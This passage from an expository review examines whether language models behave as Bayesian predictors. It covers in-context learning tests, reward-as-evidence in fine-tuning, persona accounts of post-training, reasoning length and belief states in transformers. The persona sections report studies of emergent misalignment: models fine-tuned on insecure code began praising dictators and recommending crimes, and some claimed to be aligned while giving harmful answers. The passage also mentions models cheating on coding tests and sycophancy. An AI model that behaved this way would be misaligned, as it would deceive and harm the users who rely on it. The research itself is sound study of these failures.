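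$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid\theta)\;\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

This is a mixture of sources, each producing independent outcomes, weighted by a prior $\pi(\theta)$. This is why nobody could tell Pólya's urn from a coin of unknown bias from the draws alone. It also means that an exchangeable forecaster makes Bayesian predictions even if nothing inside it resembles a prior.

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which says that a forecast should not change on average when the forecaster imagines more data. Take the coin with a uniform prior after eight heads and two tails, when the forecast for heads is 9/12, or 0.75. Another head would move the forecast to 10/13, and a tail would move it to 9/13. The observer expects a head with probability 0.75, so the expected new forecast is

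$$0.75\times\frac{10}{13}+0.25\times\frac{9}{13}=\frac{9.75}{13}=0.75.$$

The same holds for any number of simulated tosses. If a model's average forecast drifts as it conditions on its own samples, it is treating those samples as new information.

Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the other 50. If the martingale property fails, the model's prediction for a given patient can depend on how many other patients it has simulated first.

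*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. In the coin experiment, the models saw 50 tosses and then generated more. When they generated 25 tosses, most results stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian observer, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, the results fell outside that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, most models failed even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

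Falck and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate as the models saw more tosses. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

The failures on short continuations are stronger evidence than those on long ones, where, as the researchers point out, small lapses accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance of losing track at each step, the chance of at least one lapse would be 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

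A failure also shows only that the model does not treat the data as exchangeable. Web text is rarely exchangeable, so a Bayesian observer trained on it might reasonably suspect that a list of tosses contains a pattern or that the coin will change. The paper's conclusion holds for uses where order must not matter, as in the drug trial, but the model could still be doing Bayesian inference with other assumptions about the source.

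Passing the test doesn't prove much either. A forecaster who always moves a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome would pass. If the forecast of heads is 0.75, a head moves it to 0.775 and a tail to 0.675, so the expected next forecast is still 0.75. But a head followed by a tail leads to 0.6975, while a tail followed by a head leads to 0.7075, so order matters and the forecaster is not exchangeable.

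### Gathering evidence and using it

In the experiments described so far, the researcher chose the evidence. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), players chose it themselves by pressing buttons. Each of the four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses and then has to name the biased button. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds.

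A red multiplies the odds on the pressed button by 1.8 and a green multiplies them by 0.2, as with coins of bias 0.9 and 0.5. One red raises a button's probability from 25% to 37.5%, while one green lowers it to 6.25%. The best strategy is to always press the most probable available button and name the most probable one at the end, which succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who finished the experiment succeeded in about 61%, and the best language model did about as well.

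Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal decision-maker would have succeeded with each player's evidence. The gap between that rate and 67.8% measures the accuracy lost to poor sampling, and the rest of the player's loss measures poor inference.

| Player | Loss from sampling (percentage points) | Loss from inference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning, average | 5.1 | 2.9 |

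Extended reasoning mainly improved the use of evidence. In eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, it reduced the inference loss by an average of 10.9 points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. The smaller improvement in sampling doesn't seem to come from too little reasoning, since at high effort the open model gpt-oss-20b used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on sampling and only 2,000 to 5,000 on the final decision.

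The researchers then fitted a model that starts from the exact posterior and adds specific departures from it. One parameter makes either old evidence fade or early evidence dominate. Another sets how sharply choices follow the posterior. If two buttons remain with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a sharpness of 1 means naming the more probable button 60% of the time, and a sharpness of 3 means 77%. Other parameters cover favourite buttons, a habit of repeating the last press, and attempts to press unavailable buttons.

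Extended reasoning usually brought memory closer to perfect and made final choices sharper. Sharpness alone accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss between language models. Guiomar and colleagues report that the fitted model predicted new choices better than each player's overall button frequencies did, for all 38 players and conditions. Those frequencies are an easy baseline to beat, but games simulated from the fits also reproduced the inference losses (correlation 0.95) and the sampling losses (correlation 0.75). No player matches the ideal observer, but it is still useful as a common scale for measuring how far players depart from it.

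### Weighing scientific results

Unlike buttons with known probabilities, scientific evidence varies in quality and relevance. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a test from 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug reduces a certain gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell. A model sees up to 16 related experimental results and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers know the answer from an experiment they withhold from the model.

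Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 gave the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74% of the time. But their stated probabilities were too low on average, and their squared errors were no better than those of a forecaster who always says 50%. This may be partly because the models expected most such claims to fail. That prior would be reasonable in other settings, but it was too low here because the researchers made exactly half of the hypotheses true. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

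Igoe and colleagues therefore also measured changes in belief, in log odds, because these depend less on the starting point. They compared the changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true, and summarised the comparison as a slope. A slope of 1 means that updates are the right size, and a slope below 1 means that the model overreacts. Every model's slope was below 1, and the lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning. If that model moved from 50% to 80%, the evidence would on average have justified moving only to about 54.5%.

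Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 with a reward based on the squared error of its stated probability. The slope rose to 0.89, with a margin of error that included 1. Another version, trained to output a score instead of text, made the most accurate forecasts but had a slope of 0.41. A model can therefore do well on overall accuracy, as it can on average log loss, and still update incorrectly.

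They also tested whether the weights of separate results add up, as log odds should. Without training or reasoning, Qwen3's odds differed from those implied by the sum by a factor of about 5.7. Training reduced this to a factor of less than 1.3 in the versions that state a probability in words. Reasoning reduced the excess weight given to early results, both before and after training. But it did not make the trained model's forecasts more accurate, so its benefits depend on what the model can already do in a single step.

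Choosing experiments was again harder than interpreting them. When the researchers asked models which of 16 experiments to look at first, the best choices reduced uncertainty by 0.062 bits on average, compared with 0.023 for random choices. The trained model did no better when asked directly. Its probabilities were good enough to guide the choice, but it did not use them that way on its own. When a program used them to calculate the expected information from each experiment, the reduction rose to 0.155 bits.

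### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Researchers can also train a model on a Bayesian observer's answers. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It then learns which flight the user preferred. An ideal assistant updates a probability distribution over the user's preferences and recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

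Linlu Qiu and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned two copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B for this task. The first learned from the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes, and the other from the user's true choices. The first copy agreed with the assistant's recommendation 84% of the time and the other 69%, while the original model was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Reordering the earlier rounds had no significant effect on either copy, as Bayes' rule requires. The first copy also made more sensible errors. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its third, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy.

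Imitating an assistant that makes mistakes works better than training on users' true choices, probably because data are limited. By the log-loss argument, unlimited training on true choices should also lead to Bayesian forecasts. But a user's true choice in the first round is a noisy training signal because it depends on preferences the model cannot yet know, whereas the assistant's recommendation depends only on the evidence available.

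Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activations and put them into the ideal assistant's formula. For the copy trained on the assistant, this gave 86% agreement, barely more than its own recommendations did. For the copy trained on true choices, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so its activations contained relevant information that it did not fully use in its recommendations.

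### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

A researcher can measure a model's forecast of a coin flip by reading the probability it gives to "heads" as the next token, or by asking it to state a number. Zhu and Griffiths's probability identities use stated numbers, while the martingale test uses continuations sampled from the model. The two methods would agree for an ideal observer, which derives both from one posterior, but for some language models one method indicates a fit to a Bayesian observer and the other does not.

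Li and colleagues measured how closely each kind of forecast followed the evidence, on a scale where 1 means that the forecast moves one for one with the proportion of heads. When the prompt gave a record of 64 tosses, Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities scored 0.74, but its stated estimate of heads in the next 100 tosses scored only 0.02. When the prompt instead reported the coin's probability of heads, the token probabilities scored 0.01 and the stated estimate scored at least 0.5. A researcher would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model learns from data or from what it is told, depending on which kind of forecast they measured.

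Part of the gap comes from the wording of the question. When asked about the next toss instead of the next 100, the three smallest models' estimates followed the record with scores of 0.43 to 0.66. Another part comes from converting one form of evidence into another. After Qwen3-8B counted the heads in its output, its stated estimate followed the record almost perfectly, with a score of 0.96. After it wrote out 16 imaginary tosses, the score for how its token probabilities followed a summary of the counts rose from 0.27 to 1.03.

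In larger models, stated estimates and token probabilities agree more closely on what the evidence shows. Qwen3.8-27B's stated estimates followed a record of 64 tosses at 0.97, although it counted the heads correctly only 7% of the time. But forecasts that agree now can still respond differently to new evidence. In Qwen3-8B, a record of 64 tosses had the weight of 32 to 40 observations when Li and colleagues asked for an estimate, and 3 to 7 when they read the token probabilities.

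*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether one hidden number, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, can predict all of a model's answers about a question. A single number could encode any behaviour if the formulas were flexible enough, so the paper requires the probability of each choice to rise or fall steadily with the degree of belief. Li and colleagues cite its finding that a single degree of belief predicts the outputs of strong models. Their own models, with 8 to 12 billion weights, would need at least two numbers, one for the next token and one for the stated estimate.

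## Does the account survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Rational analysis starts from the problem a system has to solve, and post-training changes that problem. Reinforcement learning, for example, raises the probability of high-reward responses, whether or not they are likely as text. After such training, o1-preview still did better when the answer was likely as text, so the original objective still affects the model's behavior, but we can't predict the size of that effect from next-token prediction alone. Researchers have tried to extend the Bayesian account by treating rewards and training examples as evidence that updates the original model.

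### Reward as evidence

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives each response $x$ a score $r(x)$. The score often comes from a second network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. If the average reward were all that mattered, the best model would give the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, $\pi_0$. The new model, $\pi$, should then maximise

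$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the log-loss argument and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to one. It doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best possible model is the one with no divergence from $\pi^*$, which is $\pi^*$ itself. This model has the form of a posterior, with the original model as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the likelihood.

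Suppose the original model gives a response with probability 1%, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every alternative. With $\beta=0.2$, the reward adds 1/0.2 = 5 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by 148. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 1.5 to 1, so the probability rises to 60%.

| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | Response that started at 1% | Response that started at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
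| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 69% |

The formula implies that two responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. Habits from pre-training should therefore persist where they don't affect the reward, and fade only gradually elsewhere. This fits the o1 results, though OpenAI has not published the reward or penalty needed to calculate a numerical prediction from the formula. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states an AI agent passes through, not just for single responses.

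Korbak and colleagues mention one regularity that their account did not yet explain. Bai and colleagues had found in 2022 that average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of $D(\pi\|\pi_0)$ during training. The best models for different values of $\beta$ would show this pattern if rewards under the original model were normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Reweighting by $e^{r/\beta}$ would raise the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produce a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain in reward would be $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. But this calculation applies to the best model for each $\beta$, whereas Bai and colleagues measured models partway through training.

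### Where the equivalence ends

The result describes the best model for a given reward and penalty, but a real model can differ from it. If the penalty is very weak, the original model hardly matters and $\pi^*$ is close to collapse. Many developers also rely on stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the original. A model stopped partway may not match $\pi^*$ for any value of $\beta$.

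Training also can't reward a response that the model never produces. With $\beta=0.2$, a response with a starting probability of one in a billion and a reward advantage of 5 has an ideal final probability of 98.6%. But the model would probably never produce it during training, so it would stay rare.

Errors in the reward also change the odds of a response, just as real merit would. At $\beta=0.2$, a reward model that overrates a response by 1 multiplies its odds by 148. Such errors are likely, because people disagree about what is good. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. They argue that the Bayesian view helps by separating choosing a target distribution from trying to reach it. A developer who gets a bad model can then ask whether the target was wrong or the training fell short.

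The formula also treats each prompt separately. If the rewards concern only coding and the penalty covers all prompts, the best model answers questions about politics exactly as before. If the penalty also covers only coding prompts, the objective doesn't determine the answers about politics. Yet training on a narrow task often changes behaviour on many others, and explaining this requires some assumption about what different prompts have in common.

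### Post-training as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that what the prompts share is a character. The three researchers work at Anthropic, and they credit the general idea to many earlier writers. To predict novels and web forums, a network has to predict what particular people would say, so pre-training teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. The Assistant that answers a chatbot's users is one of them. The persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the example pairs an input $x$ with a response $y$, then for each possible character $c$,

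$$P(c\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c).$$

The main test case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. According to the persona account, a person who slips security flaws into a customer's program is more likely than average to be malicious, so each example raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious.

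Suppose the network starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant means well, and a malicious programmer is twice as likely as a well-meaning one to answer with insecure code. After ten independent examples, the two characters are about equally probable. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a security course, both characters would have written it and the odds would not have changed. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why models trained on the same code do not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts ask for insecure code. The account also covers a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying that there were 38 US states.

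Taken literally, though, Bayes' rule predicts changes far too large. Even if each insecure answer favoured malice by a factor of only 1.01, 6,000 of them would multiply the odds by about $10^{26}$. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. These rates don't refute the account, because a malicious character need not misbehave every time, and a character who is harmful only when coding also fits the data. But for the account to hold, the network would have to give the evidence much less weight than Bayes' rule does, or divide probability among several characters.

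Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to equate fine-tuning with Bayesian conditioning. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a puzzle about dice and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model gave 88% probability to the side that led to the puzzle and 1% to the other. Across 50 versions of the test, the model's probabilities before post-training were usually near 50%. A pure text predictor should not favour either side, even after training on what the Assistant is like, because the Assistant's preferences do not affect a coin toss. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the network has goals of its own, separate from those of the Assistant character.

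### What researchers find inside misaligned models

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, there should be signs of that character in the network beforehand. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for these signs with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text, then compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responded mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o towards this "toxic persona" made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed the misalignment.

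Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned, and a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in its chains of thought. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written example, so the training is more likely to have strengthened an existing disposition than to have taught a new one in detail.

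The toxic feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Other results are harder to explain by counting evidence. After training on the 6,000 insecure examples, 35 more training steps, each with four secure examples, almost eliminated the misalignment. For these 140 examples to outweigh the 6,000, each would need to provide about 43 times as much evidence. Recent examples evidently count for much more than they would in a simple Bayesian update.

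*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the persona account against accumulation, the view that training changes whatever directions help with the narrow task and that some of them happen to affect other behaviour. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on identical answers preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in activation between the two conditions gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

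Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the original model already contained something that misalignment depends on. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so it may have lost the ability to play any bad character, or even to learn from that data.

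Nadaf's other tests gave weaker support. The first training step pushed the model further towards misaligned answers when it used insecure code than when it used the same code presented as educational, as the persona account predicts. The size of this push on each question correlated with later changes (0.77 to 0.80), but mostly because answers to some questions shift more easily under any training. The expected difference disappeared in freely written answers, where models trained on the educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the insecure code.

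Bad data spread over four subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount in one subject. In Nadaf's experiments, which all used one model, spreading the data raised the probability of prewritten misaligned answers by more than the separate effects of the four subjects would explain. But when the model wrote its own answers, the rate of misaligned ones did not reliably exceed the single-subject average.

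### One character, several, or a damaged cast

A single malicious character should show up in everything the model does, including how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned system in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security or legal data always picked the aligned one, but when asked each question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of questions respectively. The version trained on insecure code recognised its own harmful answers 14% of the time and its harmless ones 97% of the time.

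A deceitful character would also claim to be aligned, so the persona account is consistent with both patterns. Weckauff and colleagues point out that it doesn't predict which dataset will produce which pattern. In a preliminary analysis, they found that harmful behaviour and self-description corresponded to nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, which suggests that fine-tuning can change one without changing the other.

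Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages the network's ability to play characters in general. They asked models from four families to fill in a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at the ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Across the four families, a measure of how consistently each character repeated its answers fell by an average of 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code, so most of this damage comes from fine-tuning of any kind. The extra damage from harmful data is still hard to explain if training only changes which character the Assistant is.

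The format of the training data matters too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in four open models that persona features control misalignment. But fine-tuning on human-written documents connected with those features did not reliably make models misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. This may be because a document by a villain is evidence about the villain, while an answer in a chat is evidence about the Assistant. Vetter and colleagues could not rule out a simpler explanation, that the difference comes from the phrasing models use when they write the data.

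### Can the persona account predict a number?

So far, the account mostly predicts the direction of a change in behaviour rather than its size. For example, it predicts that narrow training on good behaviour will also improve behaviour more widely, and it does. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that training on two types of safety problem, harassment and illegal activity, improved behaviour on other types that the researchers had excluded from the data. Predicting the size of the change would require the prior probability of each character and the probability that each character would give each training answer. Nobody has measured these for a large model.

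Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, instead use a measurement available before fine-tuning. They propose that a default persona influences a model's behaviour under every system prompt, the developer's instruction that precedes a conversation. Behaviour trained under a prompt should therefore spread widely if the prompt produces a persona similar to the default, and stay local if the persona is very different. Across 120 fine-tuned models, the distance between the two personas' average activations correlated with how narrowly the new behaviour spread, at 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model.

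They also changed the distance directly. Training a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default brought the two personas closer, and behaviour it later learned under the playful prompt spread more widely. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for departing from a reference persona cut cheating on coding tests from 42–55% to at most 0.2%. These experiments make the correlation more convincing, but a correlation predicts which behaviours will spread further, not how often they will appear.

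Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, do predict a rate. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate of unsafe answers on the subject used for training and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another subject. They found that across five models and many training settings,

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With invented values of $a=-1$ and $b=0.5$, a rate of 50% on the training subject would imply 16% on the other, and a rate of 84% would imply 31%. The researchers tested the formula by fitting the line to four models and predicting the fifth. The median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement.

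This is a numerical prediction, but it doesn't come from the persona account. Researchers have to fit the line again for each pair of subjects. One hidden trait that governs both subjects would produce such a relationship, but researchers had already found similar lines for accuracy in classification tasks, which involve no characters. The slope also depends on which layers are trained. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. A theory that treats the training examples as the only evidence doesn't explain this difference.

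### How long should a model reason?

Reinforcement learning also affects how much a model writes before it answers. Resource-rational analysis suggests a way to predict this length, by including the cost of computation in the problem. Suppose each token costs $c$ and the chance of a correct answer after $n$ tokens is $1-e^{-n/k}$, where $k$ measures difficulty. A resource-rational model would maximise

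$$1-e^{-n/k}-c\,n,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n^*=k\ln\frac{1}{c\,k}.$$

If using 100 more tokens is as bad as losing one percentage point of accuracy, the best length is about 460 tokens for $k=100$ and 2,300 for $k=1{,}000$. At $k=10{,}000$ it is zero, because the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the tokens. So reasoning should get longer as problems get harder, up to a point, and then drop to zero.

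In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested whether models adapt their effort even without an explicit penalty for using tokens. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models 3,000 puzzles, each with 3 to 16 on-off variables. Exactly two variables determined an outcome through a known logical rule, and the model had to identify them from a series of trials. It could check every pair against the trials, which requires little memory, or keep a list of possible pairs and use each trial to eliminate some. Hu and colleagues expected elimination to become more attractive as the number of pairs grew.

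The models did shift towards elimination on larger puzzles, but the shift was smaller or absent when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on" (XOR) or its opposite. Hu and colleagues attribute this to trials eliminating fewer pairs under these rules. But if each variable is independently on half the time, an XOR trial eliminates half the wrong pairs on average, while a trial for the rule "both are on" eliminates at most 37.5%. A better explanation is that eliminations are harder to keep track of under XOR. When the outcome of a "both are on" trial is positive, the model can discard every variable that was off, but an XOR trial rules out only combinations of variables.

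The responses also grew longer with more variables and more trials, and were longest for XOR and its opposite. A resource-rational account would predict this, but larger puzzles also contain more data to copy out and check. Hu and colleagues did not calculate the resources either strategy would need, so they could not predict when the models should switch between them. Their best statistical model of strategy choice, fitted afterwards, left most of the variation unexplained, with a pseudo-$R^2$ (a measure of fit for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.160. The models adapt to the puzzle, but these results don't show that they adapt optimally.

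Other studies find that models use more tokens than they need. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that write long chains of thought for easy problems, and presents a training method that shortens them considerably with little loss of accuracy. The extra length is irrational only if the objective penalizes tokens. A model rewarded only for correct answers gains nothing by being brief, so resource-rational analysis with $c=0$ would allow it to continue as long as more tokens could improve its accuracy.

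Extra reasoning that lowers accuracy is irrational, however little compute it takes. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared attempts at the same question by ten reasoning models and found that the shorter attempts were more often correct. Removing failed lines of reasoning from the text substantially improved accuracy, so those lines were themselves doing harm, even if models also write more when they are struggling. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicted, and confirmed on artificial tasks, that writing out steps should help when each step has many possible outcomes and hurt when it has few. A resource-rational formula would therefore need an accuracy curve that can fall as well as rise as reasoning gets longer, and a researcher would have to measure that curve before using it to predict how long a model should reason.

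## Are the ideal predictor's beliefs represented inside the network?

A theory of ideal forecasts can guide the study of a network's activations, even though two networks with identical outputs can work very differently inside. A network's forecast depends on earlier tokens only through the activations they produce, so an accurate network has to keep whatever information the past gives about the future. For an artificial source, researchers can calculate what that information is and then look for it in the activations.

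### What an accurate predictor has to keep

Someone forecasting the tosses of a coin with unknown bias doesn't need to remember the whole sequence, because the numbers of heads and tails are enough. Such a summary is called a predictive sufficient statistic. It is any function $s$ of the tokens so far for which

$$P(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=P(x_{n+1}\mid s(x_{1:n})).$$

*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) identifies the statistic for three kinds of source. When the order of the tokens doesn't matter, as with the coin, a few totals or averages often suffice. When the source is one of a fixed set of hypotheses, the posterior over those hypotheses is enough. For a hidden Markov model, the statistic is the belief state.

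The forecast for the next token trivially satisfies the definition, and a network has to produce that forecast anyway. But two histories can give the same forecast for the next token and different forecasts for the one after. A recurrent network that discarded the difference could never recover it, so it must keep all the information in the past about the whole future. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can look back at the earlier tokens at every step. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, therefore tested the hypothesis that transformers keep this information too.

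### Updating a belief about a hidden state

Suppose a source has two hidden states. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.2, and otherwise they emit a 0. After each token, the source stays in the same state with probability 0.8. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a 1 calculates

$$P(A\mid 1)=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2}=0.818.$$

The source may then switch, so the probability of A when the next token arrives is 0.818 × 0.8 + 0.182 × 0.2 = 0.691. The predicted probability of another 1 is 0.691 × 0.9 + 0.309 × 0.2 = 0.684, up from 0.55 at the start.

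Because the state can change, the order of the tokens now matters as well as their counts. The probability of A is 0.331 after a 1 followed by a 0, but 0.572 after a 0 followed by a 1. The last two tokens narrow the belief to one of four ranges, whatever came before them.

| Last two tokens | Possible probabilities of A |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.220 to 0.241 |
| 1, 0 | 0.276 to 0.371 |
| 0, 1 | 0.536 to 0.636 |
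| 1, 1 | 0.703 to 0.761 |

The belief never falls in the gaps between these ranges. The token before those two divides each range again, leaving a new gap in it, and every earlier token does the same. The set of possible beliefs therefore has gaps at every scale, which makes it a fractal.

With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. Each token maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside it. Repeating these maps can produce a fractal.

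### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues looked for such a fractal using a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. In their version, each state persists with probability 0.9, and the token matches the new state with probability 0.85. They trained a four-layer transformer on next-token prediction alone, then calculated the exact belief state for every input. They used linear regression to fit a map $b\approx Wa+c$ from the 64 activations $a$ in the final residual stream to the three probabilities $b$.

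The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. Several controls suggest that the regression did not create the pattern. It emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, though, the forecast for the next token determines the belief state, so the network might have been representing only its forecast. Results from a second source rule out this simpler explanation. That source repeatedly emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who doesn't know where in this cycle the sequence began can reach 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token.

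The full pattern of beliefs for this source was present in the activations of all the layers taken together, but not in the final layer alone. Distances between beliefs in the network matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, while distances between next-token forecasts matched them with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that did not affect the next-token forecast.

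Optimal prediction doesn't require beliefs to take this linear form. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The theory of the ideal predictor alone could not have predicted that trained networks represent beliefs linearly, so this is a discovery about training.

### What attention can compute

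The ideal predictor updates its beliefs recursively, computing each new belief from the previous one. An attention layer instead processes all positions at once, giving each a weighted sum of contributions from itself and earlier positions. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out how such a sum could approximate the recursive update. The approximation starts from the long-run probability of each state and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only one seen.

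In the two-state source, the long-run probability of A is 0.5. A 1 adds 0.191 to it and a 0 subtracts 0.233, and each later transition multiplies the correction by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The constrained estimate is therefore

$$P(A)\approx0.5+\sum_{s=1}^{n}c(x_s)\,0.6^{\,n-s},\qquad c(1)=0.191,\quad c(0)=-0.233.$$

| Tokens seen | Exact probability of A | Constrained estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
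| 0, 1 | 0.572 | 0.551 |
| 1, 1 | 0.746 | 0.805 |
| A long run of 1s | 0.761 | 0.977 |
| A long run of 0s | 0.220 | −0.083 |

The estimate is exact after one token, but it changes too much in response to repeated evidence and can fall outside the range of possible probabilities. A network that relies on this sum should show a distorted pattern of beliefs after attention, which a later part of the network has to correct.

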